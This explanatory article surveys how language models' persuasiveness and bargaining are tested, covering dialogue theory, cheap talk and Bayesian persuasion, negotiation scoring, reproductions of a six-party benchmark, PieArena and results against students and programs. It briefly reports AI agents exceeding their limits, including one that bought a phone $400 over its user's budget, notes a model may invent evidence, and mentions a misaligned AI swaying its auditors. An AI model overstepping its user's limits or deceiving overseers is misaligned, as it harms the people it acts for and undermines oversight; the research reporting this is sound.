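# Negotiation and debate as tests of how well language models persuade

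## What do persuasion, negotiation and debate tests each ask of a language model?

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for a policy, haggle over a price or take one side of a formal debate. Researchers use all three activities to test how persuasive the models are. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, without using force or changing their payoffs (what they stand to gain or lose from each choice). It is part of a wider skill called strategic communication, which means choosing what to say, withhold or ask based on how the other party will respond and what one wants from them. For example, a buyer who keeps quiet about how badly she needs a car is communicating strategically without arguing for anything.

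Most of the interest in measuring how well language models persuade comes from worry about the harm they could do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, list the main concerns in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. A campaign or lobbying firm with the best model could beat rivals who have the stronger case. Scammers and people who spread disinformation would no longer need many human workers. An AI system whose objectives differ from those its developers intended could sway the people who audit it. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) notes that OpenAI rated the persuasive capabilities of GPT-4o a "medium" risk, but also mentions benign uses, such as messages that encourage vaccination. Persuasiveness is hard to measure because, even among humans,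 the same kind of appeal works on some audiences and fails on others. Advertising, for instance, may sway inexperienced consumers but not experienced ones.

### How the three tests differ

| | Conversational persuasion | Negotiation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | One listener, the persuadee | The other party to the deal | A judge or an audience |
| Does anyone argue back? | The persuadee can object, but has no case to defend | Yes, a party with interests of its own | Yes, an opponent with the contrary case |
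| Are payoffs at stake? | Usually not | Yes, and the parties can change them by their offers | Not for the judge; the debaters win or lose |
| What researchers measure | Agreement, or a decision, against a baseline | Whether the parties reach a deal, and on what terms | A verdict or a vote |

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a typical conversational persuasion benchmark. Each persuadee rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with one of ten statements about British policy. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Other participants served as an active control by chatting with a model about a neutral topic, so that the effect of merely chatting would not count as persuasion. The researchers reported a percentage-point shift (pp), the difference between the groups in average agreement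 after the conversation.

In one of their experiments, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and the researchers measured how much they gave. The persuader could not offer anything in return or change what a donation cost the persuadee, so a larger donation is a result of persuasion in the strict sense, which excludes inducements such as gifts.

In a negotiation test, two or more parties mostly make each other offers. They want different terms, but each would rather have some deal than none, and researchers score the outcome by what each party gains over having no deal. In a debate test, two sides defend opposed positions under rules, and neither has to convince the other. The judge may be a person, a panel or another language model (an LLM judge).

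### Conflicts of opinion and conflicts of interest

Philosophers of argument separated these activities well before anyone tested a chatbot. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published a classification of dialogues in 1995, which Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, reprint and discuss. It sorts conversations by the situation they start from, the goal the parties share and what each party wants for itself. A persuasion dialogue starts from conflicting points of view; the shared goal is to resolve the conflict by talking, and each party wants to persuade the other. A negotiation starts from a conflict of interests together with a need to cooperate. Its shared goal is a deal, and each party wants the best of it. (The other basic types are inquiry, deliberation, information-seeking and eristic dialogue, which is roughly a quarrel.)

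In a persuasion dialogue, a party gives way by accepting a proposition. In a negotiation, Walton and Macagno explain, it concedes some good or service to get a comparable concession from the other side, and this commits it to no view about what is true. A union that lowers its wage demand from 6% to 4% in return for longer holidays has made a trade without coming to believe that 4% is fair. Walton and Macagno give a domestic example in which one party confuses the two kinds of dialogue. A wife offers to cook if her husband will wash the dishes, and he answers, "Why should I?", treating her offer as a thesis that she must prove.

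Economics has a similar boundary. Kamenica (2019) names three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, for example with payments or threats; make an action easier for them; or give them information. He calls only the third persuasion. This is narrower than everyday use, but separating persuasion from incentives is useful. An offer works through incentives. When an LLM seller gets a higher price by adding free delivery, the buyer's payoffs have changed but her opinion of the goods may not have, so the price is poor evidence that an argument changed her mind.

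Negotiation tests can also contain persuasion. Walton calls the dialogue types normative models, and real conversations need not fit them exactly. Walton and Macagno describe how one type can occur within another and help it along. In divorce mediation, a couple who are bargaining may turn to arguing about child custody, and the argument helps them reach a reasonable deal. In another case, a contractor reminds a homeowner that he gave way on steel girders for the roof, and asks her to give way on shallower foundations. She refuses to trade one for the other and asks what the safety standards are. The two look for facts for a while, and then they can go back to haggling. A negotiation transcript may therefore contain a good deal of honest argument, but the final terms don't separate its effect from that of the offers, threats and bluffs.

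Debate is a mixed type in this classification, part persuasion dialogue and part quarrel. The participants argue conflicting points of view in front of a third party and try to influence both that party and each other. The rules allow direct attacks, more so in political debates than in university ones. For testing, the third party matters most because a debater can win without persuading the opponent.

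The conversational benchmarks also fit Walton and Macagno's description of persuasion dialogue imperfectly. In that description, the respondent holds the opposite thesis and has to argue for it. A persuadee in an online experiment doesn't have to argue for a thesis and may have no firm view. Debate is closer to this description because both sides defend a thesis, but the person who decides the outcome listens without taking part.

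### Cheap talk and chosen evidence

In all three tests, the speaker wants something and the listener usually knows it, so it is not obvious why the listener should believe the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have studied this puzzle under two sets of assumptions. In models of verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. In models of cheap talk, nobody can verify the speaker's claims, and lying carries no direct penalty.

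*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of cheap talk. In its model, a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests, the more informative the message can be.

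Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the result with a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer will set her pay and workload by how able it believes she is. She would like to seem somewhat abler than she is, to earn more, but not so able that she gets a job she cannot do. The employer cannot rely on precise claims, because if it discounted them by a fixed amount, she would add that amount to her claim. Rough claims can still be informative. If the employer distinguishes only a few broad levels of ability, claiming the next level up may be too large an exaggeration to benefit her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her claims carry no information, because she would make them in any case. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, adds that talk is also uninformative in a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the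 other loses.

A persuader in a conversational benchmark tries to win agreement whether or not its claims are true. In strict game theory, the listener would therefore ignore every claim he cannot check, but real listeners do not behave that way. Farrell and Rabin think that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A listener can also judge a chain of reasoning on its merits, whoever offers it. Talk is more informative in bargaining than in the theory's worst case because both parties want a deal, even though they are opposed on the price. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk secured more gains from trade than theory allows for parties with private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying.

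*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) makes the opposite assumption, that the sender cannot lie. He chooses what evidence the receiver will see but cannot distort or hide the result. The receiver is Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and she knows the sender chose the evidence to serve his own ends. In the paper's example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must report the full outcome to a judge. He can still get more convictions than a complete investigation would produce. The evidence cannot move the judge's belief towards guilt on average, because if some results raise it, others must lower it. But if the judge was going to acquit anyway, the prosecutor loses nothing when a result makes her surer of innocence, and he gains a conviction when a result raises her belief in guilt enough.

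In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender cannot pay the receiver or otherwise change her payoffs, so the model describes persuasion without offers. Bringing the two parties' interests closer can reduce how much the sender communicates in this model, which complicates the lesson from cheap talk that closer interests allow more communication.

Cheng and You built a benchmark on this theory. One language model argues for a claim, a second model picks a stance towards it, and the score is how far the second model's stance moves in the first model's favour. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, the sender cannot falsify a result, but a language model that writes freely can invent one. Unless the experimenters check the model's claims or restrict what it may say, much of what it produces is closer to cheap talk.

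### A used bicycle in each test

Suppose that a language model plays a seller who says that a used bicycle is worth 500 dollars.

In a conversational persuasion test, the listener rates her agreement with a statement, such as "this bicycle is worth 500 dollars", before and after a conversation, but she isn't deciding whether to buy anything. The language model plays the seller and chats with her about the frame, the new tyres and the prices of similar bicycles. Suppose people who talk with the seller end at an average of 58 out of 100, and people in the active control, who chat about gardening, end at 43. The model's score is the difference, 15 percentage points. It gets the same score if it made up the prices of the similar bicycles, unless the researchers check its claims separately.

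In a negotiation test, the listener is a buyer and the same sentence is an opening demand. Suppose a language model is selling a bicycle. A neighbour has offered 350 dollars for it, and a nearby shop sells an equally good one for 450, so any price between those two leaves both parties better off than walking away. The model asks for 500 to push the final price up, and they agree on 420. The model has gained 70 of the 100 dollars that the deal was worth to the two of them, and researchers score that division, not the buyer's opinion. She may think that 500 was absurd, or may have agreed to 420 because the model threw in a lock, which is an offer and not an argument. Even if she came to believe that the bicycle was worth 500, she would pay no more than 450 while the shop had one just as good. Persuasion would raise her limit only if the model convinced her that its bicycle was better than the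 shop's, and an observer could not tell from the price alone whether that had happened.

By itself, "worth 500 dollars" is cheap talk, since the seller would say it whether the bicycle was sound or cracked. An independent mechanic's report would be different. A seller who can choose the inspection but must hand over the full result is close to the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, which they apply to a seller offering free trials. A seller with doubts about the frame might order a test of the brakes. The buyer would then learn something true, but she would be wise to ask why the seller chose that test.

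In a debate test, a second model argues that the bicycle is not worth 500 dollars. It points out that the gears are worn and that three bicycles of the same make sold for 400 dollars each last month. The seller has to answer these objections, which a persuadee who knew nothing about bicycles might never have raised. A judge who is not buying the bicycle names a winner, and the researchers compute how often each model wins over many debates. What a win measures depends largely on the judge's instructions. If the researchers ask which side argued better, the judge can give the seller the win and still think the bicycle is worth 400 dollars. To learn whether the debate changed that estimate, the researchers would have to ask for it before and after.

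## How is a negotiation turned into a score?

The bicycle seller who settled for 420 dollars gained 70 of the 100 dollars that the deal was worth to the two parties. Calculating this requires knowing the lowest price the seller would take and the highest price the buyer would pay, which people who bargain usually keep to themselves. Researchers who test language models know these figures because they invent them. They give each party a private brief containing a utility function, which assigns a number of dollars or points to every possible deal, and a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is what the party gets if the talks fail. Because the researchers have both briefs, they can calculate what the final terms are worth to each side.

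### Surplus, pie and efficiency

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that adapts exercises from MBA negotiation courses, define the main scores as follows for a deal between party 1 and party 2:

- Surplus is what a party gains over its BATNA. If the deal is worth u₁ to party 1 and its BATNA is b₁, its surplus is s₁ = u₁ − b₁.
- The total pie is the sum of the two surpluses: P = s₁ + s₂.
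- Pie share is one party's fraction of that sum: p₁ = s₁ / P.
- Efficiency is P / P\*, where P\* is the largest total pie that the parties could have reached in that scenario.

The zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) is the set of deals that give every party a positive surplus. Zhu and colleagues exclude deals at which a party only breaks even, because that party may prefer to walk away to avoid the effort and risk. A deal-breaker is a term that a party refuses whatever else it gets, and in the formulas any deal containing one has a utility of minus infinity. Parties create value when they increase the total surplus, and a party claims value when it takes a larger share of it.

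Suppose a seller has another offer of 400 dollars and the buyer will pay at most 600, so every price between the two is in the ZOPA. If they agree on 560, the seller's surplus is 560 − 400 = 160 and the buyer's is 600 − 560 = 40. The pie is 200, and the seller's share is 160 / 200, or 80%. At a price of 410 the pie would still be 200, since every dollar the seller gives up goes to the buyer. Efficiency is therefore 100% at any price, and only the split distinguishes a good bargainer from a bad one. If a careless buyer agreed to 620, the buyer's surplus would be −20 and the seller's share 110%, so researchers also have to check whether each party did better than its BATNA.

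With two issues, the terms the parties choose can also raise or lower their combined points. Suppose a recruiter and a candidate have to agree on a high or low salary and on office or remote work. The candidate gets 60 points for a high salary and 20 for remote work. The recruiter gets 30 points for a low salary and 50 for office work. Each gets nothing for the opposite terms and has a BATNA worth 10 points.

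| Deal | Candidate's surplus | Recruiter's surplus | Total pie | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High salary, office | 60 − 10 = 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 90 | 100% |
| High salary, remote | 80 − 10 = 70 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 60 | 67% |
| Low salary, office | 0 − 10 = −10 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 60 | 67% |
| Low salary, remote | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 | 33% |

Only high salary with office work and low salary with remote work are in the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). In both deals, each party gets its way on one issue, so both look like fair compromises. But with a low salary and remote work, each party gives up what it cares about most, and together they get a third of what they could have had. To avoid this, they have to find out each other's priorities, which neither can see.

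The total pie is the sum of both parties' scores. Adding scores makes sense when they are in dollars but is partly arbitrary when they are in points. If the designers doubled every number in the recruiter's brief, her preferences would stay the same, but her share of the best deal would rise from 44% to 62%. Pie shares in point-based scenarios are therefore useful for comparing two models in the same role, but much less useful for judging whether a deal was fair.

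### From Deal or No Deal to six-party games

Programs bargained for points before large language models existed. In ANAC, an annual competition that began in 2010, software agents exchange offers over a fixed list of issues, and each agent has a private utility function. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports de Jonge's finding that MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor tries to model its opponent, outperformed the strongest entrants of four years. MiCRO did this by exploiting regularities in the scenarios, so a high score partly reflected how the organisers had built the test.

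Lewis and colleagues (2017) introduced ordinary language with *Deal or No Deal?*, in which agents bargained over several issues in a written dialogue without seeing each other's rewards. The researchers trained a neural network by letting it negotiate with a copy of itself and try out possible continuations of a conversation. When such a network gets a poor deal, it is hard to tell whether it chose a bad offer or expressed a good one badly. To address this, He and colleagues (2018) separated strategy from wording in their haggling task, CraigslistBargain. One part of the system chooses a coarse move, such as a counter-offer, and another writes the sentence, so researchers can inspect the strategy by itself. This distinction also matters for measuring persuasion, because a seller's decision to hold out for 560 dollars is separate from the reasons she gives for it. Chawla and colleagues (2021)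 later published CaSiNo, a collection of dialogues about campsite supplies in which the parties bargain over several issues.

These datasets involve two parties. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tests LLMs on a harder game with six parties, adapted from a role-play used in negotiation courses. A company wants to build a sports complex, and the other parties include a funder with a veto, an environmental league, a labour union and nearby cities worried about their tourism. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, adding up to at most 100 for a whole deal, and a minimum score that it will accept. The company's agent opens with its ideal deal, the agents speak for 24 turns, and the company then makes a final proposal. The proposal succeeds if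 it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the company and the funder, as about 55 of the 720 deals do.

The main score is the percentage of games that end in such a deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted deals acceptable to all six parties, proposals that fell below the proposer's own minimum, and messages that revealed secret scores. Over 20 games, GPT-4 reached an acceptable deal in 81% and one that all six parties could accept in 33%, compared with 20% and 8% for the older GPT-3.5. But GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt told the agents to take.

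### What happened when others repeated the six-party game

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, noticed that the other five agents never vote. The program counts a party as accepting whenever the proposal meets its minimum, so these agents can affect the outcome only by convincing the company's agent. That agent may not need convincing, because the shared instructions describe the parties. If a party is called the Environmental League and the instructions mention its worry about dolphins and sea lions, its preferred option is easy to guess.

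García and colleagues therefore had one agent play the company alone, with no messages from other agents. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found an acceptable deal in 90% of these runs, compared with 80% in the full game. With only ten games per model, that difference means little, but the agent did no worse alone. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, also succeeded alone. García and colleagues concluded that the game does not measure communication or negotiation skill. They tested only two fairly weak models, and a stronger one might make better use of the other agents' messages, but the success rate cannot measure persuasiveness if an agent can achieve it without communicating.

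They also found that there is often nothing left to negotiate once the agents have found an acceptable deal. In 62 of the base game's 77 acceptable deals, no party could gain without another losing, so the agents are mostly searching for any deal that passes. This is less true of another game in the set, where 34 of the 89 acceptable deals were like this.

A second team, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, asked whether the benchmark can rank models. They ran three models on all the games. They also wrote a simple procedure that passes a deal from party to party without conversation. Each party changes the terms in its own favour, taking the issues in random order, until the deal meets that party's minimum. The table gives the percentage of final deals that were acceptable. The GPT-4 row comes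 from Abdelnabi and colleagues.

| | Base game | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81 | 65 | 70 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Mistral-Small | 80 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 35 | 15 | 55 |
| Procedure without conversation | 63 | 79 | 68 | 83 |

Mistral-Small is nearly level with GPT-4 in the base game but fails every time in game 3. It beats Qwen2.5-72B in game 2 and loses to it in the other three. Which model negotiates better depends on the game, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found no property of the games that explained the differences. The procedure without conversation does about as well as the best models. On deals that suit all six parties, it beats GPT-4 in all four games, although only by 82% to 81% in game 3.

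The choice of prompt makes models even harder to compare. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B with 16 combinations of reasoning steps. Qwen reached acceptable deals more often with every combination, but its lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points. GPT-4o mini matched or beat Qwen on unanimous deals every time. Each figure comes from 20 games, so a gap of 10 or 15 points on unanimous deals is a difference of two or three games.

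Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found errors in the original code. It lowered the company's minimum by ten points when it scored the final deal. If the company's last proposal was unreadable, it substituted an earlier one. And when a weak model left out the markers that separate private notes from public messages, the program showed its notes to everyone, so much of what looked like agents leaking secrets was a formatting fault. After a fix, the measured leakage of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 45% of messages to zero, and its success rate fell from 65% to 44%, perhaps because the other agents could no longer read its notes. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues don't think these bugs invalidate the original results, but the bugs matter for anyone who tests small models. The two reproductions also differ on the number of acceptable deals in the base game, which García and colleagues put at 77 and Carrasco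 Pollo and colleagues at 55.

Abdelnabi and colleagues intended the benchmark to stay difficult as models improve, since researchers can tighten the minimum scores or generate new games. Such changes are already needed, because two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached 90% and 95% in the base game by the time of the second reproduction. Tightening the minimum scores works as described, but the generated games are less varied than Abdelnabi and colleagues had hoped. All five existing games concern construction projects, and so did all ten that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated with the original prompt. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, they got games on other subjects, including a military budget and a conference.

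### Who sits on the other side

In most of these six-party experiments, copies of one model played all the parties. PieArena has only two parties, who exchange messages for up to six rounds. Zhu and colleagues vary the pairing depending on what they want to measure.

In mirror-play, a model negotiates with a copy of itself. Zhu and colleagues use this to measure value creation in a job offer with more issues than the example above, including a bonus, a start date and holidays. They compare each model's efficiency with that of pairs of business students. Mirror-play cannot measure value claiming, because the model's average share across the two copies is always 50%.

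In cross-play, two different models negotiate. Thirteen models negotiated a job offer, a contractor's price, and a licence for an invention. In the licence scenario, the inventor is more confident than the firm that regulators will approve the invention, so both gain if the firm pays less now and promises a larger bonus on approval. Each model played each role against every other model six times, for a total of 936 negotiations per scenario, and the researchers balanced who spoke first.

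A person can also take one side of the negotiation. Zhu and colleagues had students negotiate with GPT-5, which did better than the students on price and about as well on a job offer. Testing a model against people shows whether its methods work on someone who reasons differently. But these sessions are slow and costly to collect, and Zhu and colleagues had fewer than 150.

### PieArena's rating model

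A model's average pie share in cross-play depends partly on its opponents, its role and who spoke first. Zhu and colleagues estimate these influences together. For each negotiation they add up

η = (θ₁ − θ₂) + γx + φ

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the skills of the two models, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φ is the advantage that one role has in that scenario. The value of x is +1 if party 1 spoke first and −1 if party 2 did. A logistic function turns the sum into party 1's expected pie share, μ, which always lies between 0 and 1:

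μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

If the skill gap is 0.4 and the other effects are zero, the expected share is μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) = 1 / 1.67, or about 60%. With equal skills and no other effects, η is zero and the expected share is 50%.

Actual shares vary around the expected one. The model describes them with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

y ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

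Here y is party 1's actual share, and a higher κ means that shares cluster more closely around μ. Zhu and colleagues estimate κ separately for each scenario. For an expected share of 60%, their estimates imply a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points in the job offer and 14 in the price haggle. A model that is better by 0.4 will therefore often get the smaller share, and it takes many negotiations to establish a rating.

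The corrections for role and speaking order are large enough to matter. In the price haggle, one role had an advantage of 0.47, so a model in that role could expect a 62% share against an equally skilled opponent. Across the three scenarios, speaking first reduced an expected share of 50% to about 47%. When Zhu and colleagues predicted negotiations they had not used to fit the model, the full model missed the actual share by 14 points on average, compared with 16 without the corrections and 17 for Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo ratings also depend on the order in which the matches are processed, and the usual win-or-lose models treat a share of 51% the same as one of 95%.

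Zhu and colleagues set Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating to zero and measure the other models against it, so a rating shows only how a model compares with the others among these thirteen. Each fit also assumes that bargaining is a single skill, which is doubtful. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the scenarios separately, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the two multi-issue scenarios taken together and eleventh in the price haggle.

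### What the scores leave out

Deal rate, the percentage of negotiations that end in agreement, is the easiest score to raise by bargaining badly. In the price example, a seller who accepts any offer above 400 dollars closes every deal but may gain only a dollar each time. A seller who insists on 560 and loses three buyers in ten gains 112 dollars on average. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated freight market, where nine negotiating programs competed as shippers and as carriers. One program, which had learned by trial and error, found a partner more than 91% of the time in all three market conditions. But as a shipper it earned less than all eight rivals in two of them. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between its training data and the data it received in use.

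Sometimes the right result is no deal. Zhu and colleagues screened 232 models with a property sale in which the buyer insists on full freedom to use the site and the seller insists on preserving its current use. The price limits overlap, but no price can reconcile these demands. Each model played the scenario six times against a copy of itself, and only 149 walked away every time. A benchmark that counted agreements as successes would have given the other 83 higher scores for making deals they should have refused.

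Pie share has the opposite fault. A failed negotiation has no pie to divide, so an average of pie shares covers only completed deals and ignores the ones that a stubborn bargainer lost. A large share may also come from a weak opponent, which is why PieArena's rating adjusts for the opponent. Even with that adjustment, a larger share can mean a smaller gain. In the job example, the recruiter takes 67% of the pie with a low salary and remote work but only 44% with a high salary and office work, although her surplus is 20 points in the first deal and 40 in the second.

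Total pie and efficiency do not show who gained. The deal with a high salary and remote work has a pie of 60, twice that of the deal with a low salary and remote work, but it leaves the recruiter worse off than if she had walked away. An agent that maximizes only the total might pressure her to accept it.

These scores, like the price of the bicycle, don't isolate persuasion. The buyer's brief fixes her limit at 600 dollars, but the seller can still change her belief about the lowest price he will accept, for instance by claiming he has another offer of 550. If she believes him and pays 560, he has persuaded her. She could also pay 560 because he repeated his demand until the last round, or because she misread her brief. The researchers would record a pie share of 80% in all three cases.

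## How well do language models bargain?

Researchers judge how well a language model bargains by comparing its results with those of trained people, the ideal bargainers of economic theory, or simpler computer programs. Leading models of 2025 do about as well as business students, but they need more rounds than theory predicts. Small models usually lose to programs built for bargaining.

### Business students against GPT-5

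Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, against students in an MBA negotiation course. In one exercise, held during the final lecture, each student sold a small property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. In half of the sessions GPT-5 had scaffolding, meaning extra prompts that track the state of the talks and plan the next move. Over 68 balanced sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie, the total gain from making a deal. Its advantage over the students was significant both with and without scaffolding.

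Some of this lead may come from the role, because GPT-5 was always the buyer. Zhu and colleagues did not have students negotiate the sale with each other, so their study doesn't show how much a student buyer would have gained. When they had models haggle over price with each other, one role had a clear advantage. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also cites a 2025 study by Hasija and Castillo in which agents did better as buyers than as suppliers.

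In the other exercise, a take-home assignment, the students negotiated a job offer with several issues. They had just received coaching on how to trade concessions across issues. GPT-5 always had scaffolding, and each student was randomly assigned to play the recruiter or the candidate. In 40 balanced sessions, the students took 53.8% of the pie. If the two sides were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time, so the difference is not significant.

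The two sides may still be unequal. Shares varied widely when models negotiated the same job offer with each other. If they varied as much here, the average over 40 sessions could be off by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The students could be well ahead of GPT-5 or slightly behind it.

The first version of the PieArena paper called its results evidence of "AGI-level performance". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The revised version claims only that a leading model "matches or exceeds this human baseline in our evaluation settings". The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since one model faced students from one business school in two exercises. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students negotiated about as well as professionals, but they did not test professionals.

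### How much value do pairs of models create?

Zhu and colleagues had each of thirteen models negotiate a job offer 20 times with a copy of itself, a setup called mirror-play. In the same negotiation, 23 pairs of students reached an average efficiency of 87.4%. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| | Efficiency without scaffolding | Deals out of 20 | Efficiency with scaffolding | Deals out of 20 |
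|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 19 | 97.0% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 20 | 94.8% | 18 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 19 | 96.2% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 19 | 90.3% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 20 | 86.0% | 12 |

Without scaffolding, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more value than the students, and six of the thirteen models created significantly less. Claude Opus 4.5 was among those six, but it had the highest rating when different models negotiated a similar job offer. It was good at taking a large share from its opponents, but two copies of it missed a fifth of the value they could have created together.

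The scaffolding prompts a model to work out what the other party wants and to set a goal for each round. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students, and five did significantly better. Six models improved significantly on their earlier results. GPT-5 did not, probably because it had little room to improve.

These averages cover only negotiations that ended in a verified deal, which makes scaffolding look better than it was for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 20 deals without scaffolding and 12 with it. If every missing deal counts as zero, its average efficiency falls from 75% without scaffolding to 52% with it, and Grok 3's falls from 81% to 72%. Claude Opus 4.5's still rises, from 76% to 90%. Counting them as zero may be too harsh, because some pairs may have agreed and then recorded the terms inconsistently, though those failures would also matter to a firm using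 such an agent.

### Slower than economic theory predicts

Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a theoretical ideal. In their game, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a contract that sets a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the goods is. The ideal is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both parties update their beliefs after every move. Parties who reason this way usually settle quickly when delay lowers their payoffs, and in this game they would need 1.25 rounds on average.

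In 9,840 negotiations between models, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Before any deduction for delay, they captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and their instructions included a discount factor, which sets how much a profit shrinks with each round. If it shrinks by 10% a round, for instance, a profit of $100 is worth only $81 when the parties agree in the third round. Under Liang and Xu's assumptions, delay eliminated between 21% and 34% of the possible profit.

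The size of that loss depends on the discount factor, which Liang and Xu treat as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses from waiting. Two programs can exchange three offers very quickly, so a real firm might lose almost nothing. The number of rounds is still informative. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman (2021) in which people bargained with private information and usually agreed with little delay.

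The companies' flagship models took 3.25 rounds on average and captured 98.9% of the possible profit before discounting, compared with 2.75 rounds and 91.0% for the weakest tier. Liang and Xu suggest that the stronger models used the extra rounds to search for better contracts, while the weaker ones settled for rough early offers.

The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagships. All the agents had the profit formulas in their instructions, so the weak ones could have checked each contract before accepting it. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using such models add an automatic check on profits.

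### Losses to purpose-built programs

In November 2026, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues added nine language models to the simulated freight market described earlier, in which shippers hire carriers. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and dated from 2024 and early 2025. They ran on a single workstation. Each competed for business with three programs:

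- The simplest program, called R, follows a fixed schedule of concessions and does not try to predict its opponent.
- OPT2 fits a straight line to the opponent's past offers to predict the next one. It then estimates how likely the opponent is to accept each possible price and makes an offer with the highest expected value, or very close to it.
- ML2 learned from examples to imitate OPT2's offers, and it has a separate component that decides when to accept.

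Each language model played 40 simulated days as a carrier and 40 as a shipper. Against OPT2 and ML2, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a significant margin and won none. Against R, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and the other four were inconclusive. Two of the wins are misleading because a model could beat R by rarely completing a deal. A carrier that finds no customer scores zero, while R lost an average of 61 dollars a day.

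Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the language models. As a shipper it earned an average of 1,264 dollars a day, more than any of the three programs, although the difference was not significant. As a carrier it earned 25 dollars, compared with 69 for ML2 and 64 for OPT2. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 completed deals on only 2.5% of days, mainly because it took about 92 seconds per decision and the limit was 90. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this as much to their hardware as to the model. A smaller DeepSeek-R1 lost one negotiation because all three times it tried to accept an offer, it filled in a price field that the rules required it to leave blank.

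We can infer little about leading models from these results, because the tournament did not include them. The game also suits the programs, since the parties exchange only prices and a language model gains nothing from its ability to explain, ask or reassure. A procedure without conversation also did well in the six-party game. A program that calculates numbers directly is a strong opponent when a deal depends only on choosing good ones.

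### When one agent is stronger than the other

If people delegate their bargaining to AI agents, the quality of the agent could affect the price they pay. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports on a study of this problem by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and others. In retail negotiations, buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more than they would have with equally capable agents on both sides. Sellers with a weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. The article does not name the models.

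The two percentages are less different than they look, because one is a fraction of the price and the other a fraction of the profit. If a shop buys a phone for $800 and normally sells it for $1,000, cutting the price by 2% cuts the profit by 10%.

In the same study, one agent had a budget of $500 for an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. It negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, putting its user $400 over budget. A test that measured only the discount would count this as a success. Liang and Xu's results on loss-making contracts and PieArena's negotiations between models suggest that mainly weaker models break their limits. In PieArena, GPT-5 never accepted a deal worse than walking away, while ERNIE 4.5, a Baidu model, stayed within its limit 95% of the time.

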